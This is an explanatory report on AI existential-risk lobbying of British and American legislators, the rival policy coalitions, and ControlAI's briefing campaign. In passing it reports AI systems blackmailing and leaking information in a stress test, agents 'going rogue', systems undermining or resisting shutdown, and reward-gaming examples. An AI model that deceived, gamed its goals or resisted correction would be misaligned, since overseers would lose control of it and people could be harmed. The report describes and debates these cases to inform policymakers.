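# How AI existential-risk advocates win over legislators, and how non-specialist politicians choose between rival AI coalitions

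## What legislators are asked to judge, and what they know

Since 2023, organised groups have tried to persuade legislators, mainly in Britain and the United States, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently escape human control. Better-funded groups have lobbied the same legislators for lighter rules. Most of these legislators have no technical training, but they have to decide whether to sign a statement, back an amendment or vote for a bill while computer scientists disagree about the risk.

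Three terms are central to the dispute. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive fields, though bills word the definition differently. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Campaigners combine the three in an argument whose steps a legislator can accept or doubt separately: companies are trying to build superintelligence, they may lose control of it, and a system that powerful and beyond control could kill everyone.

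The middle step takes two forms, which the House of Lords Library, which prepares neutral briefings for members of Britain's upper house, described for a debate in January 2026. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or complex to follow, people trust automated decisions too much, or competitors who automate more are winning. In active loss of control, the systems themselves undermine supervision. They might do so by design or through misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In one stress test that the Library cites, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company, and some of the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

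### Why the experts disagree

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no accident rate to consult, as there is for aircraft. Experts reason from theory, analogy and the behaviour of weaker systems, and they do not agree on a probability. The House of Lords Library reports disagreement about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and added that ministers must take the possibility seriously.

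Both sides can interpret the evidence from existing systems in their own way, so it does not settle the matter. At the time of the Library's briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. But some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need to do so, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had reported that some of those abilities were improving. People who expect the trend to continue see this as an early warning, while sceptics see odd behaviour in contrived tests and doubt that it will grow into anything that could defeat a determined operator.

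Forecasters have a poor record even on narrower questions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies AI at work and in education, gave British parliamentarians an example in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Two companies' systems reached gold standard in 2025. This gives legislators some reason to distrust confident claims that progress will be slow, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. A forecast that superintelligence would be fatal cannot be checked in time to be of use, unlike one about a contest with a date and a marking scheme.

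### Time, staff and sources

Legislators hear this argument amid their other work, and their staff have little time to study machine learning. Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) adds that these small teams must handle both constituency work and whatever legislation is passing through Parliament.

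Congress has many aides but lacks specialists. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 12,000 aides work on Capitol Hill, about 22 for each of the 535 members, and that their average age is 27. According to the R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*, committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, and the agencies that do research for Congress have 39% fewer.

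The news site Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recounts the history of one such agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had from 1972 until the 1990s. Committee heads requested studies, a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties approved them, and the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished the office in a drive for smaller government. Its nearest successor, a science team inside Congress's audit agency, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls that team "better than nothing".

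Legislators' workload on AI has grown. Transformer reported that in 2026 state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states, and two members of the House released a draft federal framework of nearly 270 pages. The Washington Examiner noted that American lawmakers often receive large bills of any kind only hours before a vote. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that aides who come to him for help usually open with "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions.

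Legislators therefore rely on committee witnesses, their party's position, and outside groups that supply briefings, fellows and draft text. Many of the people who understand AI best work for companies with a stake in the rules. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, a chipmaker with excellent chip experts and a commercial interest in who may buy chips. Several British parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing from a group about its dangers was a change, though this group also had a position of its own.

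Some of the policymakers who must decide how to regulate AI now use it to inform their own views. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of them said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Members of Congress and their aides also use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and to draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

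### How much legislators know

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had briefed were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, most of them through occasional use of a chatbot for simple jobs such as help with a speech. The estimate covers just over 70 people she met between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 in one advocacy group's meetings. She did not test their knowledge, and politicians who accept a briefing may know more or less about AI than those who ignore the invitation. The group also has some reason to find that politicians need briefing, because it exists to brief them.

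Independent surveys give similar results, though they have weaknesses too. YouGov questioned 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% of them felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 69% of MPs lacked confidence in the existing regulators' ability to govern AI. A general election has since replaced many of those MPs.

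In the largest academic study, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. When asked whether they would feel informed enough to make decisions about AI now, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Opinions also changed considerably between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation among Republicans rose from 43% to 68%. Changes this large suggest that many officials held their initial views loosely, so lobbyists on either side can hope to change officials' minds.

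State legislators have proved harder to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Jackson Schiff (2025) emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll that drew 40 anonymous replies from the Ohio legislature. Most respondents used AI in their work, but 38% were unsure whether government should use more of it. Asked who should regulate AI, 73% of the Democrats chose the federal government, compared with 28% of the Republicans. Those percentages suggest about 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, so one different answer would shift a party's figure by four to seven points.

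In a survey that the Institute for Family Studies reported in February 2026, 57% of congressional aides favoured a mixture of federal and state rules. That is a view about who should have power, and an aide can hold it firmly while knowing little about the technology.

The British and local American surveys recorded how informed officials felt, and García Martínez recorded an impression, so none of them measured knowledge. Still, three different methods found that only a minority, between a sixth and a third, felt or seemed well informed, and they probably are a minority. The exact share in Parliament or Congress today is unknown. Awareness has certainly risen. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing at which members spoke about human-level AI and its risks in terms that would have been unthinkable months before. But members' concerns vary. *Lawmakers gathered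 quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one member worried about federal workers who feed sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic fakes, and a third about military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force.

### "A simple answer"

In 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was studying large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. On 19 September its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked two professors of computer science whether such models presented "limited risk or existential risk", and she asked for "a simple answer" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

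Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that builds and sells language models, replied first. He put language models "in the limited risk space" and saw no strong existential risk from them that would call for a national response on the scale of the responses to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said that he "would not completely disagree" about the models as they stood. He thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that working out where they fitted would be a very big step. He said the most important missing ability was making and carrying out long-term plans in the real world, which many research groups were working on. Some of his colleagues thought humanity might have as little as five years to prepare. He was more cautious, but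 could not be certain it would take more than 20.

Blunsom was rating a product that existed in 2023, while Russell was rating the line of research it belonged to, so both could be right. A peer who noted down both answers accurately would still not know whether to legislate, because that depends on whether a law should deal with today's models or their successors. Russell then described how extinction might happen, for instance through AI systems that nudge public opinion until countries drift into a nuclear war. "It frightened the life out of me," said Lord Griffiths. The chair asked one more question, again hoping for a simple answer, and then moved on for lack of time. Baroness Harding asked the panel about risks within one to three years. A cybersecurity specialist told her what his firm was seeing in real incidents, and she called his answer "extremely clear". Members can use such testimony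 immediately, so nearer and smaller dangers have an advantage in a committee room, whatever their true importance.

A similar scene took place 27 months later before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had never heard of Yudkowsky, but he had read the introduction. He asked the two witnesses how concerned they were on a scale of one to 10. "Eleven," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Mollick, who was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, settled on five but told the committee "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s".

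Neither witness held that view, and an eight on a scale of concern would not have helped the committee answer its last question, what it should recommend. Yampolskiy wanted Britain to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development. Mollick wanted a fast-moving public body that stays close to the newest systems, and public money for uses such as tutoring. The committee could not have found a middle position between those proposals by picking a number on the scale.

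A *policy ask* is the specific act that lobbyists request from a particular legislator, such as a signature, a speech, an amendment or a vote. An *advocacy coalition* is a set of organisations, officials, researchers and donors who share policy beliefs and act together over years. Several such coalitions now compete over AI. A *cue* is a signal, such as a trusted colleague's position, that a legislator uses instead of studying the issue. Swayne did not know Yudkowsky, but he read out to the committee the praise from Stephen Fry, the actor and writer, on the back cover of Yudkowsky's book. In the debate for which the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing, Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable, and in his question he cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

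On most subjects, politicians take their cue from their party. In their study of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, Jacobson and colleagues found that AI had no settled party line, and that legislators often deferred to academics and other voices whom both parties accepted. Legislators deferred less as lobbying became more coordinated and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties. Deferring to academics also works only when they agree, and they disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Politicians who cannot check the experts' claims then need some other way to choose between them.

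## The rival coalitions and what they believe

A legislator who cannot check the technical claims can still find out who makes them and what else those people believe. Political scientists do this with the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published in 1988. They designed it for disputes that combine conflicting goals, technical disagreement and several levels of government, and the dispute over AI has all three. Scholars still apply, criticise and revise the framework, as *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) describes.

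### How the framework works

Sabatier and Christopher Weible explain the method in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007). An analyst first identifies a *policy subsystem*, the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water policy in California. They include researchers and journalists as well as legislators, officials and lobbyists.

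The analyst then sorts these people's beliefs into layers. *Deep core beliefs* are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality, or how far to trust markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and apply them to almost every subject. *Policy core beliefs* are those values applied to the whole subsystem. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and how much power government should have over it. *Secondary beliefs* are about narrower matters, such as the wording of a rule or the budget of one programme.

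Evidence mainly changes secondary beliefs, because they are narrow, so overturning one takes less evidence and requires fewer people to change their minds. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, one side wants to develop land and the other wants to preserve it, but the two might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Deep core and policy core beliefs resist new information because people interpret it through what they already think. Sabatier and Weible therefore expect major policy changes to follow either a negotiated agreement or a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government.

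An *advocacy coalition* is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to some degree. A subsystem generally has between two and five coalitions. Members are prone to the *devil shift*, a tendency to think opponents more wicked and more powerful than they are. A *policy broker* mediates between coalitions and cares more about a workable settlement than about any one side's programme. Brokers have more room to negotiate settlements in the United States, where opponents can block a bill at many points, which gives its supporters reason to bargain. In Britain, a government with a majority can usually ignore the losing side.

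### Four coalitions

Sorted by policy core belief, the main participants in the AI dispute fall into four groups.

| Coalition | Members | Policy core belief | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so nobody should build it | A ban or a pause |
| Safeguards | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Anthropic | The danger is serious, but developers under binding rules can make it small | Transparency, independent testing, audits |
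| Light-touch | Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and allied groups | Heavy regulation would do more damage than the AI it restrains | Few rules, set nationally |
| Present-harms | Unions, civil-rights groups, child-safety groups, opponents of data centres | AI is already harming people, and those harms come first | Protection for workers, children and residents; limits on corporate power |

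**Prohibition.** ControlAI lobbies legislators directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has supplied much of the theory, and the Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. PauseAI organises protests. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

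The coalition's best argument is that a failure would be permanent. Engineers usually make machines safer by studying accidents, but nobody could study an accident that killed everyone. Safeguards would have to work the first time, on a system that its inspectors might not understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, conceded part of this in an essay published on 30 November 2026 and quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Even if developers succeed in aligning AI perfectly, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

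Opponents doubt that a ban would work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping development would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail because the technology gets cheaper every year and more groups are building it. A ban also needs a legal definition of when broad improvement becomes superintelligence, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, and a ban in one country could simply help competitors abroad. Campaigners answer that governments already restrict nuclear technology and the bioengineering of humans.

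The **safeguards** coalition also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but it accepts continued development. It includes the advocacy groups Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as Anthropic, which builds the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic also backs Public First Action, a nonprofit. According to The Texas Tribune, the nonprofit wants legal protection for whistleblowers, advance notice to the authorities of what AI companies are doing, and freedom for states to make their own AI laws.

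Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the coalition's best argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He therefore objects to treating AI as if it had a fixed chance of causing disaster. If he is right, rules can reduce the danger while keeping the benefits in medicine and science. Legislators who think extinction very unlikely can support the same rules, since it is useful anyway to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

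Anthropic has asked for progressively more regulation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that the company had at first supported only transparency because laws written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He thought companies should first disclose their safety procedures and tests, and later laws could use that evidence. By the time of the essay, the company wanted more than disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports, reviews by independent evaluators and stronger security, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted government to have the legal power to block dangerous models.

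His essay of 30 November set out five principles for legislation, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, lists:

- Companies must assess the risks before they train or deploy powerful models.
- Government-approved tests and outside audits can stop an unsafe model from going into use.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
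- A new model may not help to build its successor for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies may not move to more capable models until they meet matching safety standards.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. But he rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Safety experts told Common Dreams that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

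**Light-touch.** Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, backs Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants one national framework in place of separate state laws. In 2026 the White House asked Congress for something similar, a national law with a "minimally burdensome" standard that would override state laws on the same subject (*federal preemption*).

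People in this coalition tend to regard AI as a normal technology. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes this view, which holds that society will adapt to AI as it did to the printing press and the internet, and that the usual tools of public policy will be enough. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites industry warnings that the cost of compliance will drive development to countries with looser rules. It also quotes Vice-President J.D. Vance of the United States, who said in Paris in 2025 that nobody will win the future "by hand-wringing about safety".

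The coalition's strongest argument is that lawmakers who regulate a fast-changing technology early may regulate the wrong thing, as Amodei concedes in his June essay. Large companies can also bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. A company can profit from a good rule, so the accusation does not settle whether the rules are good, but it gives legislators a reason to ask how they would affect smaller firms. The case for waiting assumes that there will be time to legislate once the dangers are clearer, which both the prohibition and safeguards coalitions deny.

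The **present-harms** coalition includes unions, which want rules on how employers use AI. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that their lobbying gets workers' rights, privacy and job security into AI policy. It also warns that too much influence by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the rules would lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry controls its own regulation. Other campaigners want safeguards for children who use AI companions, or oppose the data centres that AI companies are building. Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that data centres became an issue in several races in the November 2026 midterm elections. In Texas, the dispute is partly about water.

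The coalition's best argument is that the harms it warns about already have victims, so a legislator can check the facts and use familiar legal tools, such as employment law or planning permission. But it is doubtful that this is a single coalition. Sabatier and Weible's definition requires members to share policy core beliefs and to coordinate, while parents who worry about chatbots and residents who worry about a reservoir may share only an opponent.

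### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think the danger of extinction is too speculative to guide policy. In *Annex A*, a briefing for the British government's 2023 AI summit, Read collected three of their statements. François Chollet of Google said that no existing model or technique could threaten humanity with extinction, even if one extrapolated its abilities far into the future. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it premature to discuss the safety of advanced AI before anyone had a basic design for AI as smart as a dog. Joelle Pineau, also of Meta, objected that treating one outcome as infinitely bad prevents "any rational discussion about any other outcomes".

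LeCun's and Chollet's remarks depended on the technology of the time. AI systems have since proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, so calling them primitive is less persuasive than it was. Pineau's objection is about reasoning, so better models do not affect it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives a more detailed critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that some will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. The argument conflates several claims: that power may be useful to agents with many different goals, that many of those agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. The argument needs the last and strongest claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he contends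 that its leading defences do not establish it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders reply that training could produce AI systems without such scruples. They point to experiments in which systems learned the wrong goal. One agent, which researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, which was supposed to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen, but he sees no evidence that they grow into a willingness to disempower humanity, and many of the examples come from very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, a now-old language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer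 as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states, one of which is being switched off, and assigns a value to each. Swapping the values among the states produces other possible agents. Most swaps produce agents that prefer to keep their options open, and so to avoid being switched off.

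Thorstad objects that counting possible agents does not show which ones training is likely to produce. He argues that there are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street, but their number does not make a decent person likely to choose one. He also imagines replacing the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would enter the network and stay there, so engineers would have an easy remedy. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and ignore how many there are, then the number of states does not determine what agents do, and the original result does not show whether they would resist being switched off.

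British and Californian politicians have taken existential risk from AI very seriously. He thinks this level of political interest needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that the argument from power-seeking is not yet strong enough.

This is a serious objection to one route to extinction, although Thorstad does not claim that the route is impossible. The exchange with GPT-4o is his weakest evidence, because a model that gives the right answer may still act differently. In the stress test described by the House of Lords Library, some models with harmless goals resorted to blackmail. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September 2026 after some of its own agents had gone rogue. Such behaviour falls far short of seizing power over humanity, so it does not refute his main point. However, his critique does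 not cover passive loss of control, which can happen even if no machine seeks power.

The usual reply to sceptics is that governments do not need proof before they act. In the speech that TechRadar reported, Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced. "Maybe," he said, and then argued that Congress should act now anyway. People insure their houses on the same reasoning. In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if

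*C* < Δ*p* × *L*,

where *C* is its cost, Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause.

With a large *L*, even a small Δ*p* can justify a cheap measure such as publishing test results. A permanent ban would sacrifice far more benefits, and it might barely lower the probability if other countries ignored it. Making *L* infinite does not help, because it would justify any measure with any chance of working, however costly, which is Pineau's complaint. Sanders's reply therefore answers anyone who demands proof, but not Thorstad, who asks only that more drastic policies have stronger arguments behind them.

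### The charge of distraction

Some members of the present-harms coalition reject both the warnings of catastrophe and the light-touch response to them. According to Read, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, holds that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing. On this view, legislators should ignore the hype and require transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

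The charge has some force because legislators have little time. A member of Parliament who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on chatbots that give children bad advice. But bills on present harms can fail for other reasons. The Texas Tribune found that hundreds of AI bills, including ones on privacy and discrimination, had stalled in Congress because Republican leaders showed no interest in regulating the technology. The same reluctance has held up bills on catastrophic risk.

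The two sets of concerns are sometimes compatible. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes what lawyers call an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. It suggests that people worried about near-term risks and people worried about long-term risks could both support norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and protection for public debate. According to Read, critics such as the Distributed AI Research Institute also want to prevent the pursuit of human-level AI, which brings them close to the prohibition coalition even though they think its reasons are hype. Sanders combines the two agendas. His speech calling for a ban on superintelligence also dealt with jobs and health, and he had earlier proposed a moratorium on new data centres.

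This kind of cooperation depends on the policy. An outside auditor can test the same model for discrimination and for dangerous abilities. But an AI system that passes every test for loss of control may still replace workers, so a union would be right to want more than those tests.

### Companies and parties that do not fit

Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to place because their leaders warn about systems their companies are building. In a 2023 interview that Read quotes, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Three years later, Anthropic was a leading developer and had just completed the largest stock-market flotation in history. Amodei says other people will build powerful AI anyway, so it matters how they do it. This could be a sincere belief, a commercial convenience or both.

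The framework doesn't help much in telling which. It treats a company's commercial interests as beliefs, and *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to understand EU pharmaceutical policy* acknowledges that this may be awkward in an industry where people more often see a conflict of interest. Sabatier and Weible themselves cite research on offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more to economic groups than to groups with a cause. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than essays. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much. Its shares rose by about a tenth on the day he announced it, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

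Anthropic's change of policy fits the framework. The company has consistently said that the danger is serious and that development should continue, which are policy core beliefs. Its preferred policy instruments have changed from disclosure to audits and waiting periods, but beliefs about instruments are secondary beliefs.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. *AI progress and recommendations* argued that AI at around today's level should face minimal extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork", and treated superintelligence as a separate matter. On 9 September 2026 the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On 4 November its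 head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, questioned his sincerity because the company had earlier opposed such rules.

Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November went further by proposing that shared safety standards limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grows, and in the company's view, society should decide how far to let superintelligence go. But the essay went less far on enforcement, leaving open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts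 text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Brockman is also one of the backers of Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want lighter rules. His two positions overlap more than they seem to, because OpenAI and the super PAC network both want national rules. They could differ greatly over how strict those rules should be, so a legislator who hears from both should ask what the national law would require. Brockman may also have changed his mind since giving the money, which he did before OpenAI's public appeals of late 2026. TVN24's *Limity dla sztucznej inteligencji. Nowy plan lidera* reported that OpenAI presents its programme as a third way between fear of AI and the fastest possible development. A policy broker would offer roughly the same thing, but OpenAI would have to obey the resulting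 law and expects to profit under it.

The AI coalitions do not match the political parties any better. Saunders finds in *AIPolitics 18* that AI divides both American parties internally. Sabatier and Weible's theory might suggest otherwise, since it places the ordinary left-right division among deep core beliefs. In Texas, groups aligned with Public First Action supported the Democrat Colin Allred and the Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in the 2026 congressional primaries. Allred wanted a federal framework that left state laws in place. Mealer wanted uniform national rules and endorsed the White House plan, although Public First Action wants states to keep their powers.

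These alliances may not last. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI law, while most Republicans have followed President Trump in resisting one. Sabatier and Weible designed their framework to explain change over a decade or more, in subsystems where agencies and interest groups have had specialist staff for years. But organised lobbying of legislators about extinction from AI began only in 2023, and some participants are still choosing a side.

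## How a briefing campaign recruits legislators

ControlAI wants legislators to join the prohibition coalition. Since late 2024 it has approached British legislators directly, mostly one meeting at a time. lgonza (a username) and a co-author describe the campaign as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement. Ninety-three sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three advisers in an organisation of nine to 15 people did the parliamentary work.

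Almost all the evidence about this campaign comes from ControlAI or people close to it, and they have reasons to present it as a success. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. The organisation wants more money, and Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that it needs about $50 million a year for a real chance of an international ban. But ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so anyone can check the signatures, and García Martínez describes her difficulties as well as her results.

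### Getting a meeting

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others too, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone did not reply, she assumed they were busy and wrote again, and she reports that nobody was angry with her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested.

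Politicians attended all but 14 of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. She tried out new arguments on aides, because they asked more questions than their employers and told her plainly what they had not understood.

The campaign focuses on backbenchers and peers, while technology companies focus on ministers. lgonza counted ministerial meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and found at least 530 with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

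### The 45-minute briefing

García Martínez told a reader that no two conversations were the same, but her rule was to keep about 80% of the pitch constant and experiment with the rest. Her accounts are detailed enough to reconstruct a typical meeting.

She opens by quoting a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If she told politicians on her own authority that AI might cause extinction, they would ask how, and an adviser from a small nonprofit would have to prove it. She then shows them the list of signatories. She introduces Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and points out Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Some politicians remark that even Bill Gates signed it.

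The list is an effective cue for people who can't assess the science, but it is one-sided, as campaigners' material usually is. A politician who saw only the list would not learn that other prominent researchers, such as LeCun, disagree.

Next, García Martínez explains why the people who build AI might fail to control it. She says that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make a modern AI system by feeding large amounts of data to a neural network, which adjusts itself, and they cannot read the result as they would read code. She cites Amodei, who guessed on a podcast that researchers understood perhaps 3% of how the systems work. Politicians, many of whom assume that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does, were very surprised to learn that nobody had programmed these systems to deceive people or resist being switched off.

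She then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She argues that if AI is similarly dangerous, it should meet similar standards. García Martínez notes that an opponent must either reject the comparison or argue that the standards in those industries are too strict. She keeps the examples short because a politician may spend the rest of the meeting discussing them.

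This argument supports testing better than it supports prohibition. Governments let companies build bridges and sell drugs once the companies have shown that these are safe. ControlAI wants prohibition because it believes nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, but the history of bridges provides no evidence for that claim about AI.

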